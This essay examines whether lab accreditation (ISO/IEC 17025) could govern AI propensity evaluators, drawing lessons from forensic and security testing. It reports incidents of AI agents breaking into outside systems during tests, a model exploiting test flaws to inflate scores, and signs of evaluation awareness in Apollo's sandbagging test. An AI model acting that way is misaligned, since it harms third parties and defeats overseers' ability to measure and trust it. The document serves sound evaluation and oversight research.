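The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, are a framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer states what the product is meant to protect and how. A laboratory then examines the design, tests the product and looks for ways to break in. Laboratories share a published methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, so they can verify an established method, which propensity evaluators mostly lack. They also evaluate a specified version of the product, which stays the same during the evaluation.

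*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, 2021) follows the clause order of ISO/IEC 17025 and adds requirements for these laboratories. Evaluators may not evaluate a product that they helped to develop or gave advice on, or one that their own organisation develops. The laboratory must review every evaluator's competence in each test method once a year and retrain evaluators when the criteria or the methodology change. It must also isolate its test networks from outside influences.

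Most of this would transfer easily to AI. For example, someone who helped a developer train a model not to deceive shouldn't then measure its deception rate. But a competent and independent laboratory can still miss a vulnerability, and a customer can't estimate from these rules how often that happens.

Gatri and colleagues (2026), in *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories*, describe one accredited laboratory in Tunisia from the inside. The laboratory assessed a client's product against a European security standard for connected consumer devices. Of 68 groups of tests, 41 applied. In the draft assessment, 40 of the 41 verdicts were "inconclusive" and one was a fail. After an internal review, 38 were passes, one was a fail and two were inconclusive. Gatri and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better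 evidence records and clearer decision rules rather than more testing.

The review corrected at least one mistake, where the laboratory had treated a mandatory requirement as one the manufacturer could choose not to claim. That verdict became a fail. The review also left fewer verdicts undecided, but the case included no device with known flaws, so nobody could check whether the 37 verdicts that changed from inconclusive to pass were correct. The researchers, one of whom founded the laboratory, say that their figures don't establish predictive validity.

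Outside assessors also found weaknesses. The laboratory had reissued a report under its original number, and customers were in effect declaring their own compliance by filling in checklists. It also had the wrong criterion for comparing its results with another laboratory's, the normalised error:

normalised error = (result A − result B) / √(U_A² + U_B²)

Here U is each laboratory's expanded uncertainty, usually twice its standard uncertainty, and a value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. The formula can't be applied to pass/fail verdicts, because a pass and a fail have no numerical difference.

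The normalised error works for a propensity rate, but only if the uncertainties are complete. Suppose two laboratories each do 200 runs, and one finds deception in 11% of them and the other in 4%. If they include only sampling error, their expanded uncertainties are 4.4 and 2.8 percentage points and the normalised error is 1.3, so the results disagree. If each uses the full standard uncertainty of 3.5 points from the five-laboratory example, the normalised error is 0.7 and the results agree.

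To handle changing tools, the laboratory keeps a list of authorised computers and stores each verdict's raw outputs with the tool versions, the configuration, the decision rule and a hash of every file. This approach would suit AI evaluators well, and they could apply it to the scaffold and the judge model.

Gatri and colleagues defend the two remaining inconclusive verdicts as proper results, since forcing a decision without enough evidence risks a false pass. Inconclusive verdicts have also caused a long argument in forensic science, because an error rate can depend almost entirely on how researchers count them.

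### Firearms: an error rate that depends on the undecided cases

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets or shoeprints and report whether two marks have the same source. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence for such methods and distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its use. It has validity as applied if an examiner has used it reliably in a particular case. These correspond roughly to validation and verification, although validity as applied also covers what the examiner did and claimed in that case.

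For methods that rely on judgement, PCAST accepts only "black-box" studies as proof of foundational validity. In these studies, as *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains, researchers give examiners items whose true origin only the researchers know, then count the wrong answers without recording how the examiners reached them.

PCAST concluded that accreditation, proficiency testing and experience can't replace such studies. It accepted fingerprint comparison, whose false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It rejected bitemark comparison, for which the available studies typically found false-positive rates above 10%. Firearms comparison fell short because only one properly designed study existed, which estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 66.

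ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation, so an assessor could have demanded these error rates. But the standard requires validation to be only as extensive as the method's use demands. If a whole profession considers training and experience sufficient, an assessor who knows the field may well agree.

A judge model would also need a black-box study, in which an evaluator measures how often its verdicts are right. PCAST allows objective methods to be validated step by step, but although a judge model is automated, nobody has specified the steps by which it classifies a reply as deceptive.

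*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study of the kind PCAST wanted. The three researchers work at the FBI's laboratory, and they excluded the FBI's own examiners from the study. The 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases, each time comparing one item with two from a known gun. About a third were true matches, and the researchers chose guns and ammunition that would make the comparisons difficult. The table gives the verdicts on bullets, except for a few sets that were unsuitable or incompletely recorded.

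| Verdict | Same gun | Different gun |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 |

The examiners wrongly identified a gun in 20 of 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, or 0.7%. (A beta-binomial model puts the average examiner's rate at 0.66%, with a 95% interval from 0.31% to 1.42%.) But they were undecided in nearly two-thirds of these comparisons. Excluding the undecided cases raises the error rate to 2.0%, and counting them all as errors raises it to 66%.

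Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive verdict can't be false, because it makes no claim about the source, and that it protects against wrong identifications. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) objects that researchers almost always count these verdicts as correct. That would let an examiner get a perfect score by never deciding anything, though counting them as errors would be unfair to an examiner whose bullet is too damaged to judge. It is better to publish the full table of verdicts. An evaluator whose judge marks 14 of 200 transcripts as deceptive and 20 as unclear should report both numbers, because the rate of deception could be anywhere from 7% to 17%.

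Error rates also varied widely between examiners, which the average doesn't show. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and one of the ten wrongly identified 4 of the 18 non-matching sets they examined. A defendant needs to know how accurate the examiner in their own case is, which is why PCAST also wants individual proficiency tests.

The study can't show what accreditation contributes. Of the 157 examiners who answered the question about accreditation, 139 worked in accredited laboratories, but Monson and colleagues had asked everyone not to use their laboratory's quality procedures. Review by a second examiner, for example, might have caught some of the errors. But the volunteers also knew they were in a study and may have taken more care than usual, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test.

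### A low error rate with poor agreement

The same project also sent some bullets out again without telling the examiners. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) examined how often the verdicts agreed.

| | Bullets from the same gun | Bullets from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Same examiner gives the same verdict | 79% | 65% |
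| Two examiners give the same verdict | 68% | 31% |

The project's report described this as satisfactory because agreement was generally better than chance. Dorfman and Valliant reply that this standard is far too low. If examiners had picked verdicts at random, with the same frequencies as in the repeat test, they would have agreed about 28% of the time on bullets from different guns. Two examiners who saw the same bullets agreed 31% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing if their verdicts had similar frequencies.

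Some of this disagreement is minor, because the scale has three grades of inconclusive. But even when those grades are merged, two examiners disagreed on 45% of the bullets from different guns. The error rate can still be below 1% because most of the disagreement was between "inconclusive" and "elimination", and neither counts as an error for these bullets. An evaluator who published only a judge model's error rate could hide equally poor agreement.

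### What the practitioners objected to

Prosecutors and forensic scientists attacked PCAST's report as soon as it appeared. The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria and hadn't said how many studies were enough. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) asked for at least two properly designed studies to show that the result is reproducible. Two is fairly arbitrary, but the reason for wanting more than one is sound.

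The American prosecutors' association, NDAA (2016), said that PCAST was wrong to treat comparison methods as a branch of metrology. This classification makes little difference in court, because an examiner who testifies that a particular gun fired a bullet could be wrong, and researchers can measure how often such testimony is wrong.

Fingerprint specialists had a better objection: they worried that an emphasis on black-box studies would take money from research into how examiners decide, which could eventually lead to objective methods that replace judgement. PCAST largely agreed, but only for methods whose error rates were already known. AI evaluators also need both kinds of research. A black-box study can show that a judge misses a third of all lies, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out that the missed lies are all indirect.

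Poor design can make a black-box study almost worthless. In a "closed-set" study, every bullet has its matching gun somewhere in the set, so an examiner can find matches by elimination. According to PCAST, such studies have underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive verdicts by more than a hundredfold. The audits of 56 model organisms had a related weakness. Every model had a planted behavior, so the audits couldn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

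Validation also covers only the range tested. PCAST found enough evidence to support using software to interpret mixed DNA samples when there were three contributors and the person of interest had supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. In a New York murder case, two programs reached different conclusions about whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of a sample, and the judge excluded the evidence because the method had not been tested enough. Likewise, a deception test that works on model organisms lying in 30% of runs needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for models that lie in 1%.

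### What British accreditation did not prevent

The worst British failures involved toxicology, which relies heavily on instruments. In January 2017, Randox Testing Services investigated an anomaly in a report, found that someone had manipulated quality control data and told the police. The company said that numerous audits by the accreditation agency had missed the manipulation, as had other forensic companies and defence experts. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2017) identified more than 10,000 cases that might be affected, three-quarters of them traffic offences such as drug driving.

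The manipulation was hard to detect, though the company has an interest in stressing that others missed it too. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Manipulation of Data* (2019) discusses a high-profile case, without naming the organisation, in which a few experts at an accredited laboratory allegedly altered an instrument's raw data before analysis. Anyone who received only the analysed data could not have seen the changes. The Forensic Science Regulator (2024) later announced that the police would take no further action against seven suspects in an investigation of Randox and another company, Trimega.

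A propensity test is open to the same abuse if an analyst can delete awkward runs before the judge scores them. The evaluator can make this harder by having the software save every transcript where the analyst can't edit it. An assessor could then compare the number of runs started with the number scored.

Later regulation has been stricter, but slow. The Justice Gap's *'Inexcusable' failures in capacity in forensics market, reports watchdog* quotes a former regulator's finding that no provider of image comparison held the correct accreditation. Parliament gave the regulator statutory powers in 2021, and the first statutory code followed in 2023, according to a parliamentary hearing. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2022* counts 51 forensic activities in the code, 34 of which were subject to it at the start. In December 2022, the regulator issued a statement about a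 large quality failure in drug-driving analysis at another company, Synlab. The regulator's *Lessons learnt review* later examined organisational factors and the effectiveness of regulation.

For crime scene examination, which comes under the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020, the Forensic Science Regulator (2026) replaced an April 2027 deadline with a series of milestones because many organisations needed more flexibility.

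Two of the British measures would be useful to AI evaluators well before accreditation is common. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice*, practitioners must state in every report whether they complied with the code, so a court can see when they did not. The Regulator also commissioned a joint exercise for companies that locate phones from mobile network data, because they needed to compare their results to gain accreditation. Laboratories that compete for customers may never organise such a comparison themselves.

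### Toxicology: a good laboratory and a relevant test

Toxicologists increasingly test chemicals "in vitro", on cells or tissue in a dish. In a skin irritation test, for example, a laboratory applies a chemical to skin tissue grown from human cells and measures how many of the cells survive. Measuring survival properly does not establish that survival in a dish predicts irritation in people.

In its guidance, the OECD, whose test guidelines many chemical regulators use, treats accreditation as evidence on the first question, whether the laboratory can perform the test properly and consistently. The OECD also has a quality system for safety studies, Good Laboratory Practice, which differs from accreditation in history and purpose.

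Validating an in vitro method for use by regulators is a separate job. Researchers in several laboratories test chemicals whose effects in people or animals are already known. They check reliability, meaning whether the laboratories agree, and relevance, meaning whether the results correspond to the effect that regulators care about. A method can be reliable without being relevant. For example, if cell survival had nothing to do with irritation, the laboratories could agree on how many cells survived without learning whether a chemical is an irritant.

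ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation for the stated use, but a laboratory can define that use very narrowly. An evaluator could legitimately be accredited to measure only "the rate of deception in these 40 scenarios", and a customer could easily assume the accreditation covers more.

### What the other fields had

These fields all had advantages that propensity testing lacks, though not the same ones.

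| Field | Known samples | Stability of the item | Shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | Portions contaminated on purpose | Fair, though bacteria can grow or die | Yes |
| Common Criteria | Possible, with planted flaws | Good, a specified product version | Yes |
| Firearms | Bullets from known guns | Good | A common scale, applied by judgement |
| In vitro toxicology | Chemicals with known effects | Good for the chemical, less so for the cells | Yes |
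| Propensity testing | Model organisms, with doubtful realism | Good for downloaded weights, poor for hosted models | No |

Known samples are useful only if people test methods on them properly. Anyone with a gun can produce a bullet of known origin, yet courts had accepted firearms evidence for about a century before researchers ran the first study that PCAST considered well designed. Evaluators could avoid a similar delay in testing their scorers. In the bookkeeping test, the ledger shows whether the model invented an entry, so researchers can establish the truth about many transcripts without a judge model. They could give these transcripts to various judge models and human readers, then publish the misses, false alarms and undecided cases.

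That would validate the scoring of transcripts but not the deception rate. A black-box study tests judgments about single cases, such as a firearms examiner's verdict on whether a particular gun fired a particular bullet. A deception rate describes how a model will behave across many situations, so it is closer to a toxicologist's claim that a result in a dish predicts an effect in people. Toxicologists could check their claims against chemicals that had already harmed someone. Evaluators would need models whose rate of deception in real use is known, for instance from companies that had audited a random sample of their bookkeeping assistants' work.

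## Whether independent evaluators could meet the requirements

ISO/IEC 17025 has requirements for how a laboratory is run as well as for its methods. An assessor who visits a water laboratory checks whether its method for lead works, and also asks who pays the laboratory, how it labels samples, and what it did the last time something went wrong. An organisation that tests AI models would have to meet all of these requirements, even if its test of deception were perfectly validated.

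In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that standards for accrediting them were at an early stage. The best-known evaluators are METR, which tests how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming. Government bodies such as UK AISI also test models. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Their publications give a fair idea of which clauses of ISO/IEC 17025 they could meet.

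### Payment and other pressures

Clause 4.1 requires a laboratory to keep identifying risks to its impartiality and to show how it removes or reduces each one. It doesn't forbid payment by the company whose product is being tested, which is how many testing laboratories earn their income.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. But according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts access and free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could withdraw that benefit, so it belongs on METR's list of risks.

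Faculty, Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator (one that works inside the company), has more to explain about its independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. ISO/IEC 17025 is less strict, so Faculty could keep the relationship if it convinced an assessor that its safeguards worked, for instance by showing that nobody with a stake in the joint business could influence a result.

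Evaluators' dependence on access is harder to manage than their dependence on payment, because developers choose who may test their unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

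METR and Redwood deserve credit for the admission, and clause 4.1 covers pressures of this kind as well as financial ones. But an evaluator alone can do little to reduce the risk. A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but UK AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements, so it has much the same problem.

### The right to publish

Clause 4.2 requires a laboratory to keep nearly everything it learns or produces during a test confidential, unless the customer publishes it or agrees that the laboratory may, or the law requires disclosure. This suits a food company that wants to check a recipe privately, but it gives an accredited evaluator no more right than an unaccredited one to publish an AI developer's bad result. Accreditation would therefore not settle the main dispute between evaluators and developers, which is over publication.

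METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it (METR, 2026). Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

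METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms in a pilot that summer, in which each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

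In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

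Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI goes further than the summer pilot. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. But OpenAI can restrict which supporting evidence becomes public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) both discuss this restriction.

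Selective publication can bias the published results even when every laboratory does good work. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of runs and each laboratory's result has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 percentage points. If a developer commissions two tests and publishes only the lower result, the published figure will average 8%. If it commissions five and publishes only the lowest, the average will be about 6%. The developer and the laboratories can prevent this by agreeing before testing that every completed result will be published, with a note of anything removed. A laboratory can write that into its contract without breaching clause 4.2. Alternatively, a different customer could commission the tests, such as a company that wants to buy the model, but that customer can't provide access before release.

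### Staff, test items and records

Clause 6.2 requires a laboratory to document the competence needed for every job that affects results, and to keep records of training, authorisation and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people have both skill in drawing out a model's abilities and deep knowledge of a subject. A laboratory can still comply, because it sets its own competence requirements. For the bookkeeping test, it could give each new reader 100 transcripts in which the ledger shows whether the model lied, authorise readers who classify at least 95 correctly, and repeat the exercise every year.

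Identifying the test item is harder. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a version without some of its usual restrictions, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. A laboratory should log the two versions as separate items. But METR used them through OpenAI's servers, where an evaluator can't run a checksum on the weights. ISO/IEC 17025 allows for this by requiring the laboratory to mark information that came from the customer, and to add a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the result. A report could state that the developer identified the model as the release version and that the laboratory couldn't confirm this.

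A developer may also change the model after the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the released version may differ too much from the one evaluators tested weeks earlier. They recommend continued access to the same version after newer ones appear, so that others can replicate the test and developers can't pick the most flattering runs.

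Clause 7.5 requires records detailed enough to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. A propensity evaluator should keep complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning where the developer provides it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5.

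Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging shows why evaluators need a model's reasoning traces as well as its answers. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its deployment. In one test, the model answered every question correctly both in the runs with this warning and in the comparison runs. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation in 52% of the runs with the warning and in none of the comparison runs. Those signs are the main reason to doubt the perfect score, and a laboratory that kept only the answers would have missed them.

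Working in a developer's offices also makes it harder to meet the requirements for records. An accredited laboratory has to control its own records and show them to assessors, but in the summer pilot METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. A laboratory working this way would need a contract requiring the developer to keep the files unaltered for a set period and let the assessor see them. Evaluators may also receive incomplete data. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

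### Test environments that reached real systems

Clause 6.3 requires facilities that don't compromise results, and clause 7.10 specifies what a laboratory must do when its work goes wrong. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested evaluators on both requirements.

UK AISI ran a simulated hacking exercise with two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, in line with its standard procedures. Reuters reported that in 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19. UK AISI found no real-world harm.

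The exercise began on 25 July. Three days later, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It informed OpenAI on 3 August.

The other incident involved Irregular, whose tests were meant to have no internet connection. The models were told there was none, but a configuration mistake had left one open. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected outsiders were notified. Irregular has also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

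Irregular's case is a failure of facilities. It also affects the measurements, because a model that has internet access despite being told it doesn't isn't taking the intended test. Clause 7.10 would require Irregular to identify which earlier results the fault affected, for every customer that used the environment, and to recall reports if necessary.

UK AISI's case is more awkward for supporters of accreditation. The internet connection was part of the procedure, so an assessor who checked only whether staff followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong with it. The agents had a list of systems they must not attack but no explicit rules on using the open internet, and UK AISI identified this lack of rules as a possible cause. Clause 6.3 is also mainly about valid results, so the accreditation body, the customer or the law would have to set an additional requirement to protect strangers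 from the test.

The responses to both incidents included stopping work, assessing its effects and informing customers, which is much of what clause 7.10 requires. The clause sets no deadline for notification, but taking six days after detection to inform OpenAI seems slow when a model has reached outside systems. OpenAI said it would review isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification in outside tests, and Irregular is preparing a paper on running such tests safely.

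A propensity test usually needs to give the model far less freedom than a hacking exercise does, but it still carries some of this risk. The mailbox in the bookkeeping scenario must not be able to send real email, and the fictional wholesaler should use a web address reserved for testing. Before every batch, the evaluator should check from inside the environment that outside connections fail. These checks take little effort, and an evaluator could start making them immediately.

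### What evaluators already report

Clause 7.8 lists what a test report must contain, including the method, the exact item tested, the dates, the results and any departures from the method. The report must also state the uncertainty when it matters to how someone uses the result.

Published guidance for AI evaluators comes close to this. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, says that evaluators should state the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals in almost every report, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74 to 89%. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, though ISED separately recommends human checks on judge models.

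OpenAI wants reports to also include the token budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold and any cheating by the model. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, an apparent time horizon of about 13 hours fell to 6 after human reviewers removed successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Neither OpenAI's guidance nor the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers propensity testing. Evaluators can meet the reporting clause now, but they have no shared format for describing the scenarios or the judge in a propensity report.

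ISED also advises keeping much of a test set secret. A laboratory can do this and still let its assessor read every scenario in confidence, which would give readers some assurance about material they can't inspect.

### How much access a propensity test needs

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds things like the probabilities of possible next tokens and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the model's internal workings.

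Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. If the manager asks whether the accounts balance and the model must answer with one word, a single request can show that the probability of "yes" is, for example, 7%. Without token probabilities, an evaluator would need hundreds of runs for a decent estimate. They help much less when the model works through a long task, because whether it lies then depends on thousands of earlier tokens. For most propensity tests, black-box access with visible reasoning, fixed settings and a large number of permitted runs would give evaluators much of what they need.

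Time is a tighter constraint. Charnock and colleagues report that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests.

In 20 days, a laboratory with an already validated method could run the main test, repeat it in full, and check one or two conditions known to affect the rate. For the main test, it might generate 1,000 transcripts over a weekend and have two of its three readers read each of 300 transcripts. At ten minutes per reading, that takes 100 hours, or about a week for the three readers. One week would cover the main test and little else, and neither period is long enough to validate a new method.

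In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised much more than this, saying that embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

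Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, a large improvement on a week of remote access. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that their access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and it chooses which employees they may speak to freely. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the September pledge.

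Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

These complaints are serious, but they concern a different service from laboratory testing. An evaluator can measure how often a fixed version of a model lies in described situations without reading the developer's messages. Judging whether a company notices and acts on bad behaviour is closer to auditing, and it requires those messages or something like them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its proposal on checking developers' safety claims and borrows from auditing in other industries.

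A customer may need both services. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Accredited testing of the released model's deception rate would have missed it for the same reason.

### The price of a validation study

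Suppose eight laboratories each test the same model under eight sets of conditions, running each of 100 scenarios ten times per set. That makes 8 × 8 × 100 × 10 = 64,000 transcripts. The estimate below assumes round prices and short office tasks that use 50,000 tokens per run.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 3.2 billion tokens at $5 per million | $16,000 |
| Judge model | Reads every transcript once, at the same price | $16,000 |
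| Human scoring | 2,000 transcripts, two readers, ten minutes each, $60 an hour | $40,000 |
| Work at eight laboratories | Three person-months each, at $15,000 a month | $360,000 |
| Coordination and analysis | Twelve person-months at $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | | $612,000 |

Staff time makes up nearly 90% of the total cost, not counting the cost of reading transcripts. Having two people read all 64,000 transcripts would add more than $1.2 million, but a well-chosen sample is enough. If readers check 1,000 transcripts that the judge flagged and 1,000 that it didn't, and find lies in 1% of the unflagged ones, they can estimate the share of all unflagged transcripts that contain lies to within about 0.6 percentage points.

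Long tasks would make the study more expensive. In a UK AISI hacking evaluation that OpenAI cites, the budget ranged from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model runs alone would cost $3.2 million at 10 million tokens a run and $32 million at 100 million. It would then make sense for one laboratory to test all eight sets of conditions and the other seven only the standard set. This would reduce the total to 15,000 transcripts, but the study would no longer show whether a change of conditions affects some laboratories more than others.

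The estimate also covers only one model. Adding a model organism and a matching blank would triple the number of runs and add $64,000 to the cost if the tasks are short.

Six months is a fairly optimistic schedule for the study: two to write the protocol, two for the laboratories to build and try out their code, one for the runs and scoring, and one for analysis. METR lists five evaluation reports on OpenAI models between February 2025 and June 2026, about one every four months. METR doesn't test every release, so new versions appear more often than that. The model in the study would probably be out of date before the results were ready.

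This matters less than it seems, because the study validates the method, and chemists don't repeat a collaborative study for every new well they test. Evaluators would still need to run a short ruggedness test on each new model. They would also need a downloaded judge model, so that at least the measuring instrument stays the same.

### Legal demands and European standards

The EU's code of practice requires the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues find that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. They propose their own interpretation, in which the three terms correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Such access would help an evaluator meet ISO/IEC 17025, but it wouldn't show that the evaluator was competent.

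Technical standards could have more effect under the EU's AI Act. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. If such a standard contained a deception test, companies and authorities would need laboratories whose results they could rely on.

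Bisconti and Galisai accept that it is unrealistic to expect identical outputs from AI. They define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, and want laboratories to report how much results vary across runs and hardware. Testing laboratories would call much of this repeatability and ruggedness. They also suggest that companies supply ready-made test environments for others to rerun. This would make checking easier but would have the same drawback as a shared program in a collaborative study.

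In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 that includes independent evaluation. The one-page accord doesn't say how evaluators should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

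### The dispute over early accreditation

The argument for starting soon is that common standards would impose discipline and make results easier to compare. Without them, Bisconti and Galisai argue, every company must invent its own proof and every assessor must judge unfamiliar evidence. They consider standards necessary even though the methods are immature. The Frontier Model Forum wants accreditation frameworks to identify qualified assessors, and says that the lack of technical standards already makes results hard to compare. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also calls for qualified examiners and suggests learning from assurance in financial services.

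Much of the discipline that ISO/IEC 17025 requires doesn't depend on a mature science. A laboratory can keep its original transcripts, record changes of judge model and investigate a faulty environment even if nobody knows how to predict deception in real firms. Preparing for an assessment would probably have led somebody at Irregular to check the network connection.

Accreditation could also give false assurance. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from models to systems of several agents adds many more sources of variance. Accreditation solves neither problem, and accredited forensic laboratories have used methods with unknown error rates for decades. Supporters can point to the limits stated in the scope of accreditation,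 but these help only customers who read it.

Another objection is that accreditation could freeze methods that ought to change. NIST decided not to prescribe methods in its proposed standard on AI testing because they are still changing. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting encourages gaming and limits innovation. ISO/IEC 17025 is more flexible than this objection suggests, since it allows laboratory-developed methods, and some accreditation bodies grant flexible scopes that let a laboratory change a method within agreed limits. But each important change requires new validation, and a laboratory that has just paid for one study will be reluctant to pay for another, so it may keep using outdated scenarios even if no rule requires it to.

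The cost would be proportionally highest for small evaluators. If a quality system takes one full-time employee, it uses a sixth of a team of six but less than 2% of a team of sixty. Many current evaluators are small nonprofits, and a rule that only accredited laboratories may test models could shift the work to large consulting firms with other business to protect. METR supports trying external evaluation without the "additional friction" of formal oversight for now.

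The objections are much weaker against a small, voluntary start than against compulsory accreditation or accreditation for "deception testing" in general. A laboratory could apply for a scope such as "classification of stored transcripts for invented ledger entries, by a stated procedure". It could show that it recognises this one kind of lie by checking its classifications against the ledger, and other laboratories could score the same transcripts. Later scopes could add running a fixed set of scenarios, once several laboratories had shown that they get similar rates.

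### Which requirements are within reach

| Requirement | When evaluators could meet it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality: known conflicts | Now | A list of payments, free tokens and other business, with safeguards |
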